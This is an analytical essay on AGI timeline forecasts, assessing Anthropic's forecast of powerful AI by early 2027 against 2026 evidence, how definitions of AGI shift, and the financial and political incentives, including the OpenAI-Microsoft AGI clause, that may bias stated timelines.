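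Past trends may underestimate future progress if AI speeds up its own development. Greenblatt agreed that this could happen eventually, but thought the effect would be large only when AI could do far more of the research. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times as fast, overall AI progress might be only about 70% faster, since it also depends on other things, such as computing power. He put the probability of a tenfold engineering speed-up by the end of 2026 at about 15%. He also thought that a breakthrough large enough to change the trend came about once every ten years.

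Even if engineering had been fully automated by December 2026, he would not have thought powerful AI likely by early 2027. AI's last few weaknesses can take a long time to fix, and AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. He thought the gap between automated engineering and powerful AI might be anywhere from very short to about four years.

He had more sympathy for a simpler argument. In the eighteen months to late 2025, AI had gone from barely being able to do multi-step software work to being fairly good at it, so another eighteen months at that rate might be enough. He admitted that the time-horizon trend had been used to make predictions for only a short time, and that people may have noticed it partly because it happened to look regular. This made him less certain but did not change his overall view.

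He also said in advance how new evidence would change his estimate. If AI was speeding up research engineers threefold in June 2026 and usually finishing tasks of several weeks, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15%, and his median arrival date would be the start of 2031. So he would still have thought the forecast would probably fail even if progress in the first half of 2026 had matched the required path.

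### Task lengths in 2026

The milestone about writing code by hand is the easiest to check. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. That roughly fits the path's description of March, although Anthropic's own figure in May was only "over 80%". But the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to uplift, so this match is weak evidence for the forecast.

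How much AI speeds up engineers would be a better measure, but nobody has measured it well. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic staff, in informal polls, put the gain from the company's best internal model at around twelvefold. That would be well above the path's 5x for September, but METR considers these self-reports very weak evidence.

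OpenAI has published figures that are more directly comparable with the milestones on task length. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, by October 2026 its agents were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. On the path consistent with Anthropic's forecast, AI would by then usually complete engineering tasks that take many months. Three months of work is about 500 hours, so on this measure the path overestimated task length by a factor of more than 100.

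The figures were also somewhat below Greenblatt's own forecast. If the odds of success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks keep multiplying at the same rate as between March and October, the agents will reach a 50% success rate around the start of February 2027. He had expected AI to manage tasks of nearly a day by the end of 2026, so on this measure his forecast would be a month or two too early.

OpenAI's sample covers many kinds of research work, including communication (69% success) and analysis (58%), while Greenblatt's milestones concern only engineering. OpenAI's agents might also do better or worse than Anthropic's. But the results by type of work suggest that AI would still be behind the path if the sample covered only engineering. The success rate was 43% for building research infrastructure and 25% for writing software that runs models for users. The latter is close to the path's example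 for June, at which AI was supposed to succeed most of the time. OpenAI also found that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, whereas AI on the path would usually have noticed its own failures by September.

METR's test suite gives a result more favourable to the forecast, because by June Claude Mythos Preview had reached the time horizon that Greenblatt expected for December 2026. Its measured horizon of 16 hours (8 after Greenblatt's halving) is a lower bound, so the true horizon could be as long as the two weeks that the path gives for June. The OpenAI figures deserve more weight because they come from actual work inside an AI company, which is what the milestones describe, though OpenAI graded that work itself.

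### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Greenblatt's forecast of how much AI would speed up AI development was less accurate. He expected progress in 2026 to run at only 1.15 to 1.3 times its earlier pace, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors). In September 2026 Anthropic still reported no sustained twofold acceleration, but it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in that month's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in its later report on Haiku 5.5.

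On 5 November METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. METR's researchers thought the true figure could lie anywhere between 1.3 and 3. They had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's training data, computing power and results for unreleased models, and had interviewed staff. Their estimate was higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

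This estimate weakens Anthropic's September finding but doesn't quite overturn it, because both of METR's ranges include values below 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. After reading her colleagues' report, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, and guessed that about 80% of it came from using AI. If so, AI alone was making progress roughly 80% faster. That is more than the 70% Greenblatt had expected from making engineers ten times faster, which he had thought unlikely before 2027. Perhaps engineers had sped up much more than he expected, or AI was also helping with parts of research he had treated as bottlenecks. Either way, he relied too heavily on his argument that large accelerations come late. In May, METR (2026) had criticised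 Anthropic's February risk report for a similar gap, because it did not allow for AI speeding up research substantially before automating it completely.

A third explanation is that the benchmarks overstate the gain. The index covers tasks that a computer can grade, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reported METR's warning that the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look fast. OpenAI's data give this more cautious view some support. Its capabilities index rose by 16.4 points in the year from August 2025, against the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured across the industry since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, well within Greenblatt's range, although the two indexes use different tests and cannot be compared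 directly.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. The company removed it because the details could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to trust its judgement more than they should.

A doubled pace affects how soon the remaining milestones could follow, but it is not one of them. Models can improve twice as fast and still be unable to do an engineer's job alone, as seems to have been the case in October 2026. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

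### How much research AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a closer measure of Greenblatt's first criterion, which requires AI to do virtually all of the research with almost no human help. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

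The index had risen quickly, but its projected growth depends on which curve is fitted. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 95% in March 2027, about when the path would have AI R&D fully automated. A straight line through the same two points reaches 95% around the end of 2027. Two readings are too few to tell which curve is right. Because growth could be S-shaped, a share of 26% in August is weaker evidence against early 2027 than it looks, provided that work Claude leads under supervision would soon become work it can do alone.

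METR's interviews give some reason to doubt that. Staff told its researchers that AI mostly assisted with Anthropic's research and made few contributions by itself, though they saw signs that this would soon change. In a reply to the report, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". He replied less than two months before the path's date for automating research engineering.

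There is much less evidence on the other two criteria. Anthropic pointed to CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later. But reproducing a finished study is far easier than running a company's research. None of these measures covers the third criterion, since an AI that does well at AI research could still fail at most office jobs.

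On task length, the year's results were much closer to Greenblatt's forecast than to the path, but he was probably too cautious about the pace of progress. Powerful AI by July 2027 still looks unlikely, because AI would have about nine months to go from failing most four-to-eight-hour research tasks to running all AI research. The odds have also fallen because powerful AI did not arrive before October 2026. Greenblatt pointed out that anyone who gave it a 50% chance of arriving by early 2027 presumably gave it more than a 25% chance of arriving before that October. Someone who gave it exactly 25% before October, and has learned nothing since except that it did not arrive, should now lower her 50% to 33% (25 of the remaining 75 points).

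### Whether Anthropic still stands by the date

Amodei has kept giving dates, but they have moved. In Fortune's (2026) summary of his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), powerful AI may arrive "as soon as the next one to two years", or between January 2027 and January 2028. A month later, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel introduced him as believing that the country of geniuses was "just a few years away", which is broad enough to fit almost any short timeline.

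Amodei most recently restated the forecast in June 2026, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is "likely" if AI's scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more computing power) continue for "only a year or two longer". Counting from that month gives mid-2027 to mid-2028. Only the start of this range meets Greenblatt's deadline. In October 2024 the earliest date Amodei gave was between one and a little over two years away, and twenty months later it was still about a year away. He had become more confident, changing "could" to "likely", but he also attached a condition to the June forecast.

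That condition may matter if early 2027 passes without powerful AI. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down the improvement of their models. If they did so, Anthropic could reasonably argue that the forecast had assumed no deliberate slowdown. The argument would be weak for the period up to October, when METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

McCandlish's reply in November gave no date for powerful AI. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its safety policy. By early December 2026, the company appeared not to have repeated or withdrawn its forecast of late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt had given Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, and had asked its supporters to admit the error openly if it failed. His test would not require that until July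 2027, although "late 2026" is nearly over.

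## How the meaning of AGI shifts

Anthropic's forecast describes what powerful AI would be able to do, but many forecasts of AGI do not define the term, or the speaker later changes the definition. Definitional drift is a change in what people take "AGI" to mean while the word, and often the predicted date, stays the same.

A change in what a forecaster means by "AGI" can change her timeline even if she learns nothing new about AI. Suppose her median is 2040 for AI that can do everything a person can, and 2031 for AI that can do most office work. If she uses "AGI" to mean the first in January and the second in May, her AGI timeline shortens by nine years. Any system that satisfies a strict definition also satisfies a looser version of it, so the date for the looser version can't be later than the date for the strict one.

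### The main definitions

OpenAI's charter reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out, such a system has to be able to do many kinds of work without a person directing every step. The definition leaves open whether physical work counts. If it does, and people could do 60% of all valuable work on a computer (an invented figure), a system without a body would have to outperform them at five-sixths of that work to reach half of the total. If the share were below 50%, no system without a body could qualify.

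Even OpenAI's definition varies between news reports. On the day the company released GPT-6 Astra, *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quoted the charter, while *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gave OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A system could be generally smarter than humans without being autonomous or outperforming them at any particular share of the economy's work.

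In 2023 a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a graded scheme in *Levels of AGI*. It rates systems separately on how general they are and how well they perform. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and its level depends on how it compares with people:

| Level | Performance across a wide range of non-physical tasks |
|---|---|
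| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person |

The team put the chatbots of 2023 at level 1 and thought that level 2 best matched what many people had meant by AGI.

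Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, also treats generality and performance as separate. In his view, as Musser describes it in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, were general but barely articulate. In 2023, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because LLMs could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

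Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses a much stricter definition than his own company's researchers. At Davos in January 2026 he said AGI would have to show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can and I mean all". His examples were a theory as original as Einstein's general relativity and a completely new genre of art, and he added the physical intelligence of athletes. The critic Gary Marcus quotes the passage in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026). Musk's standard, AI smarter than the smartest human, sounds similar, but he did not list the abilities it would need.

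*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors, tries to make the concept measurable. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, such as mathematics, vision, working memory and long-term memory storage, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, with nothing for long-term memory storage. This definition is the easiest to check, but the equal weights can mislead. A system could score 90% without being able to remember anything from one week to the next, a limitation that would keep a person out of most jobs.

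### Four kinds of drift

Developers can shift the meaning of AGI by lowering the threshold so that a weaker system counts. In December 2024 Altman told the DealBook Summit that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". Alex Heath, reporting the remark for The Verge, contrasted it with OpenAI's claim less than two years earlier that AGI could "elevate humanity". Altman now expected a world that "mostly goes on in mostly the same way" after AGI, with the larger changes coming on the way to superintelligence. The example is ambiguous, because he may have had the same system in mind and changed only his view of its effects. Even so, anyone who had planned around OpenAI's earlier description would now need a different date.

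Some definitions of AGI are narrower because they leave out certain kinds of task. According to R&D World, Brockman predicted in spring 2026 that AGI would arrive within a couple of years, and described it as AI that could do almost any intellectual task "of how you use your computer". That description excludes economically valuable work such as nursing and plumbing.

A speaker can also replace the term AGI. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was calling the term not useful, as Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*. In October he offered the goal of an automated researcher "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI" (quoted in TechRadar). This isn't definitional drift in the strict sense, because the word changes too, but it has a similar effect if people stop asking what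 became of the old forecast.

The last kind of shift goes in the other direction and raises the bar. When a system passes a test, people decide that passing it never required real intelligence. Musser writes that the field did this after computers won at chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared, but that AI companies are now trying to erase the distinction between human and machine. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness.

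### Claims of arrival in 2026

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in the spring that AGI had already arrived. His test was modest: an AI agent would have to create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away". R&D World reported that Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. According to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), he said on Nvidia's earnings call on 26 August that AGI had arrived for many tasks. That qualification drops the requirement that AGI be general. Huang saw little point in arguing about AGI, because the industry hasn't agreed on what intelligence is.

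Brockman's estimate rose within a few months. In the spring he put himself at "70 to 80% there". The Verge's *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* reported that he also gave a figure of 80% and said the models were capable but "not fully connected to the world". By that account, part of the remaining gap lay in how people used the models rather than in the models' abilities. At the briefing on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and added that people looking back might date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*.

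It is less clear whether OpenAI as a company made the claim. Franzen wrote that the company says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, but Business Standard found no such formal claim in the launch materials. The safest reading is that OpenAI's president holds this view and was happy for reporters to print it.

Altman has been less consistent. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He conceded that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to The Verge's *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. In *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*, a TIME interview by Heath (2026), he forecast an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Also in the days before Astra's launch, he called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best "an irrelevant marketing term", according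 to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

Altman can hold both views without contradicting himself, but his forecast is then about when he will apply a label that he considers irrelevant.

By early December 2026 the forecast appeared to be neither fulfilled nor withdrawn. Brockman's opinion of Astra doesn't fulfil it, because the forecast depends on what Altman calls AGI. Altman had expected Astra to be OpenAI's first model to "invent new things" in a way that mattered, an ability Infobae describes as close to his idea of AGI. But he doesn't seem to have called Astra AGI since its release. On 30 November he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which treats limits on superintelligence as still ahead. The next day Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, Business Standard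 reported, but he didn't say that AGI had arrived.

Altman's forecast still has until 31 December to come true. The system may be internal, so OpenAI could have one that he considers AGI without outsiders knowing. If he hasn't confirmed it by the end of the year, it would be fair to count the forecast as wrong, since he made it publicly and could easily confirm it.

### GPT-6 Astra under nine definitions

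Astra is a useful test case because so many people have judged it. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it succeeded at 72.6% of tasks and took about 40 minutes for each, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows. Axios reported that it also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Ben Goertzel, who was researching AGI long before companies took up the term, told Musser that Astra works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

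The verdicts below are judgements from this evidence, and all of them concern the same model.

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: does things that nobody directly trained it to do | Yes | By their account, the LLMs of 2023 already qualified |
| Huang: can create a short-lived billion-dollar app | Yes, by his account | He said months earlier that AI had reached this point |
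| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Yes | The chatbots of 2023 were already at this level |
| Google DeepMind, level 2 | Perhaps | Strong at much skilled work, but uneven |
| Brockman in spring 2026: almost any intellectual task on a computer | Not quite | Fails more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0 |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | Middling scores on office work, and no physical work |
| Hendrycks and co-authors: all ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Probably not | GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and Astra would need full marks |
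| Musk: smarter than the smartest human | No, if this means at everything | Goertzel has found nothing it can do that he can't |
| Hassabis in January 2026 | No | No theory to compare with Einstein's, and no body |

Depending on the definition, AGI arrived by 2023, arrived in 2026, or has not arrived yet. Better measurements would settle the question under only a few of these definitions. Scoring ten points higher on OSWorld might change the answer under Brockman's definition, but not under Hassabis's or Huang's.

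The charter's row is the most open to dispute. A score of 59.3% on office tasks doesn't show how the AI compares with people, who might score higher or lower on the same tasks. An employer might also prefer an AI that succeeds six times in ten to a more reliable person if the AI is cheap enough and its failures are easy to spot. Someone could reasonably call Astra AGI under the charter if they count only computer work and think cost matters as much as reliability, but not if they include physical work.

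Astra doesn't quite meet the description Brockman gave in the spring, when he expected AI to reach at least a minimum standard on almost any intellectual task at a computer. New evidence may have persuaded him, since he had probably seen more of the model's work than the benchmarks cover, or he may have lowered the standard. His remarks at the briefing don't show which.

### Hassabis's two dates

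At Davos, Hassabis said that AGI was five to ten years away, or between January 2031 and January 2036. In late May he told an audience at Stanford that it was "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". In four months, the middle of his range had moved three years earlier, from mid-2033 to about 2030, and the range had narrowed from five years to roughly two.

The change has two possible parts, which add up to the whole:

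change in date = (new date, new definition − old date, new definition) + (old date, new definition − old date, old definition)

The three-year change in Hassabis's AGI date could reflect new evidence, a looser definition of AGI, or both. If he was using a looser definition in May, and would have given mid-2032 for it in January, then the change in definition accounts for one of the three years and evidence for the other two. But nobody seems to have asked him in January about a looser definition, and his May remark, as Marcus quotes it, doesn't include a definition. The only public dates are the old one under the old definition and the new one under an unknown definition, so it isn't possible to work out how much of the change came from each cause.

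There was new evidence by the end of May, when METR had put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. But in January Hassabis had already discounted similar progress, saying that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI however many Erdős problems (a famous set of open questions in mathematics) they solved. Success at longer software tasks is only indirect evidence of progress towards new theories of physics or in robotics. It could still justify an earlier date for AGI if Hassabis had come to expect AI to speed up the rest of the research.

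Hassabis may also have had the same probability distribution in mind both times. If he thought 2031 most likely but much later dates quite possible, he could have given the broad range at Davos and something close to the peak at Stanford. In that case, "plus or minus a year" made him sound much more certain than he was. Marcus, who prefers the January estimate, treats the two remarks as a plain contradiction, which is too strong because both ranges include early 2031. Asking Hassabis for a date under his January definition would be the simplest way to settle the question.

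### Learning about a vague concept

The meaning of AGI can shift without anyone being dishonest. People once thought that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. The computer that did so in 1997 could do almost nothing else, and people who then stopped using chess as a test had learned that it didn't require general intelligence. AI companies can make a similar argument for revising what they mean by "human level". OpenAI published its charter in 2018, before anyone had seen a model like today's, which Brockman describes as superhuman at writing code but stuck on some very basic tasks. A single threshold works poorly for such a system, and Altman has a point when he calls the term AGI poorly defined.

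A developer who changes their definition of AGI honestly leaves the old forecast standing so that others can still check it. To his credit, Altman has said openly that he is dissatisfied with the term. But he kept giving dates for AGI anyway, and he hasn't said which definition each of his earlier forecasts used. Hassabis did better in January by stating his definition and his date together, and at Davos he objected to turning AGI into "a marketing term".

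Sceptics are also accused of shifting the meaning of AGI, in their case by making it harder to reach. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should be more compact than a person and learn better from far less reading. A system could do every job in the economy and still fail that test, because the test concerns how the system learns rather than what it can do. Bach's view isn't evidence that he has changed his definition, since he may have held it for decades. It would be if he had once said that doing the jobs was enough.

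Marcus is harder to classify. He likes to list silly mistakes, such as a model drawing five hands when asked for three, and when developers fix one mistake he can move on to another. But he has made the same underlying complaint since 1998, that these systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data. He has also suggested that AGI may be the wrong goal for now, and R&D World reports that his favourite AI is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of molecules. A sceptic who said only that AGI may be the wrong goal for now would be replacing the term, much as Altman did.

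But Marcus has made a forecast that others can check. He accepts Hassabis's January definition and says that AGI will not arrive this decade. The weakness of the forecast is that the definition requires a combination of abilities no one has ever had: Einstein's gift for physics, Mozart's for music and an elite athlete's control of the body. Marcus could therefore be right even if AI took over every office job before 2030.

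## Incentives that could bias a stated timeline

Company heads who say that AGI is near usually gain something if people believe them. The case for distrusting their dates rests on three premises:

1. A near date brings the speaker benefits that a distant one would not.
2. The speaker loses little if the date turns out to be wrong.
3. People adjust what they say about AGI to these gains and losses.

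If all three are true, developers' stated timelines will tend to be earlier than their evidence supports. That wouldn't show that AGI is far away, because developers would have the same incentives if it were close.

Jessica Taylor, who later graded the forecasts for 2025, argued in 2019 that someone who wants a very large sum for an AI project has to claim the project is worth it, and that it is worth more if AGI is close. She pointed to the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union put €1.3 billion into the project, and the prediction failed. She also cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

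Taylor thought the way AI researchers treated their critics made the bias worse. When Gary Marcus listed the failings of deep learning, some researchers told him to propose something better or to take his complaints to the field instead of the press. If critics may speak only when they have a rival plan for building AGI, people will hear little besides plans for building it.

Taylor's readers rightly pointed out that Yann LeCun, one of the researchers who had told Marcus to offer an alternative, had been saying in public that truly intelligent machines were very far off, so he can hardly have been protecting a short timeline. Other readers objected that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. A researcher who says that AGI is remote but that narrow AI will be profound can attract funding without frightening anyone. Universities and non-profits also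 gain when people think a technology is dangerous and needs expert guidance. Taylor replied that she had never argued that AGI must be far away because business leaders thought it was near. She accepted that some pressures push the other way, but thought the pressure towards short timelines was having large effects.

The executives' ten-year forecast runs to 2029, so it is still unresolved. In 2025, one participant in the 2019 discussion wrote that the people promoting AI, whatever their incentives, had been right that most others underrated it. Even if the incentives made the executives too optimistic, their critics may have been too pessimistic by a wider margin.

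### Lying, motivated reasoning and selective disclosure

Much of the quarrel in 2019 was about Taylor's use of the word "scam" to describe short timelines. She wrote that people were being duped into believing a lie. Several readers thought this blurred the difference between a liar and someone who honestly reports a biased conclusion. Taylor answered that she didn't know how much the fraudster Bernie Madoff had deceived himself, and that his pyramid scheme worked the same way regardless.

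The difference between lying, motivated reasoning and selective disclosure matters to anyone trying to correct for bias in a stated timeline. A developer who is lying gives a date she doesn't believe. With motivated reasoning, she believes the date, but only because she checked the arguments against it more strictly than the arguments for it. Selective disclosure can bias a timeline without any false belief, because she chooses which true things to say.

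The hypothetical forecaster whose most likely year was 2029 could give that year to an investor and tell a regulator that AGI will probably not arrive before 2031. Both statements would be true, but the investor would come away expecting AGI much sooner than the regulator would.

Asking her to publish the whole distribution would solve that problem. It wouldn't fix motivated reasoning, because she would sincerely believe the too-early distribution she published. It also wouldn't stop her from lying unless she risked a penalty.

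It is often hard to tell afterwards which of these happened. Taylor cited the Cold War "missile gap" as a precedent, calling it a lie the US Air Force told to justify building more nuclear weapons. One reader pointed out that the source she linked described faulty intelligence that politicians then exploited, which is closer to motivated reasoning combined with selective disclosure.

### Money and staff

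A near date helps a developer raise money because investors discount distant payoffs. An investor who wants a return of 20% a year will pay $16 today for $100 in ten years (100 / 1.2¹⁰), but $58 for $100 in three years. Moving the expected date of AGI from ten years away to three therefore makes a stake in it worth 3.6 times as much, even if the profit stays the same.

OpenAI's founders, including Elon Musk, decided that they needed a for-profit company to raise large sums and attract the best staff, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). By April 2026 OpenAI had a valuation of $852 billion to justify and was looking towards a stock market listing, as The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Investors also say AGI is close. When the Stargate data centre project was announced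 at the White House in January 2025, Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) quote him as an example of how a vague term helps technology companies collect billions in private capital and public spending.

It is less clear that investors favour companies that predict AGI soon. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Yet in June 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". OpenAI's largest backer was evidently willing to invest without sharing its view of AGI. Other investors may have cared more about the date, but testing that would require comparing similar companies with different stated timelines, and there are too few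 AI companies of OpenAI's size.

Recruitment creates a similar incentive. Staff who receive shares benefit from a higher valuation, and a researcher choosing between a university and a company may feel more urgency if AGI seems three years away. Hanna and Bender mention that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used to lead chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office. The chants may have kept staff motivated, but they are also some evidence that he meant it, because his colleagues could see the models for themselves. Companies also attract people who already expect AGI soon, which can produce early dates without anyone exaggerating.

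### Policy and rivalry

A government that expects AGI within its own term has more reason to listen to the companies building it. Anthropic told the US government that powerful AI would arrive during its term, a much firmer claim than Dario Amodei had made in his essay for general readers. Adjusting the claim to suit the audience would explain the difference, but so would careless drafting.

Hanna and Bender argue that promises of AGI have helped win public support for data centres and limit regulation. Their example is a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 as part of a funding bill. But people can also cite imminent AGI to argue for strict rules, so the political benefit of predicting a near date depends on what else the speaker tells politicians.

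Appeals for funding also usually mention a rival. The argument is that if someone less careful is about to build AGI, a careful company should hurry, and people should give it the money it needs. This argument depends on AGI being near, since there would be little point in racing towards something forty years away. Taylor noticed the argument in 2019 and compared it with Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme launched in 1982 that other countries treated as a threat and that most people now consider a failure.

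Musk's dispute with OpenAI illustrates how rivalry may shape such claims. During the trial of his lawsuit in spring 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt implied that Musk became more worried about safety whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Savitt had a professional reason to discredit Musk, and a person can reasonably worry more about a technology he doesn't control. Still, the suggestion could in principle be tested by comparing what Musk said while he was at OpenAI, after he left, and while running a competitor.

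### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, OpenAI had a much more direct reason to say that AGI had arrived. A clause in its agreement with Microsoft would cut back Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI. The full contract has never been public, so the details come from company announcements and leaks.

When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money for computing power, implying that Microsoft would have no right to AGI itself. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI, but Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract needs something more concrete than "most economically valuable work". According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Futurism, some Microsoft executives considered the AGI clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but Microsoft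 accepted it because it was so far behind in AI.

In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in all. This test has little to do with intelligence, since a system could fail it despite making original discoveries in physics, if nobody would pay for them, or pass it by being very good at selling advertisements. Because the systems only had to be able to generate the profits, there was also room to argue that OpenAI had met the test long before it had earned the money.

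Accounts of this version conflict. Futurism describes the profit test as a separate route called "sufficient AGI", which OpenAI could use in addition to an ordinary declaration. The Decoder noted that a source had told The Information that Microsoft would have access to everything OpenAI developed until 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If that source was right, the clause posed much less of a risk to Microsoft than most reports suggested.

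The companies replaced these terms in October 2025. OpenAI could no longer declare AGI alone, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would still lose its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 anyway. The companies confirmed in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged, but they dropped the clause in April. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

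| Terms | Who decides that AGI has arrived, and how | What Microsoft would lose | Who gains from an early declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI, by the definition in its charter | Rights to later technology | OpenAI |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, with a test of about $100 billion in profits | Rights to later technology, though one source disputed this | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares, then a panel verifies | Revenue share, exclusivity and research access | OpenAI, but less than before |
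| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | Neither company |

Microsoft received 20% of OpenAI's revenue. If OpenAI had earned $40 billion in a year (an invented figure), ending the share a year earlier would have saved it $8 billion. The leaders of the two companies held the views that suited them. According to people quoted by OODA Loop, OpenAI's executives believed that they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025). The worry had some basis, since the Wall Street Journal's sources said that OpenAI's executives had discussed declaring AGI when they released a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer.

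A forecast in an interview wouldn't have triggered the clause, but it could have strengthened OpenAI's position in the negotiations, because a threat to declare AGI is more believable from someone who has been saying for months that it is close. Altman did not use this advantage consistently. In August 2025, while the talks were still going on, he called AGI an unhelpful term, even though it might be worth billions of dollars a year to his company.

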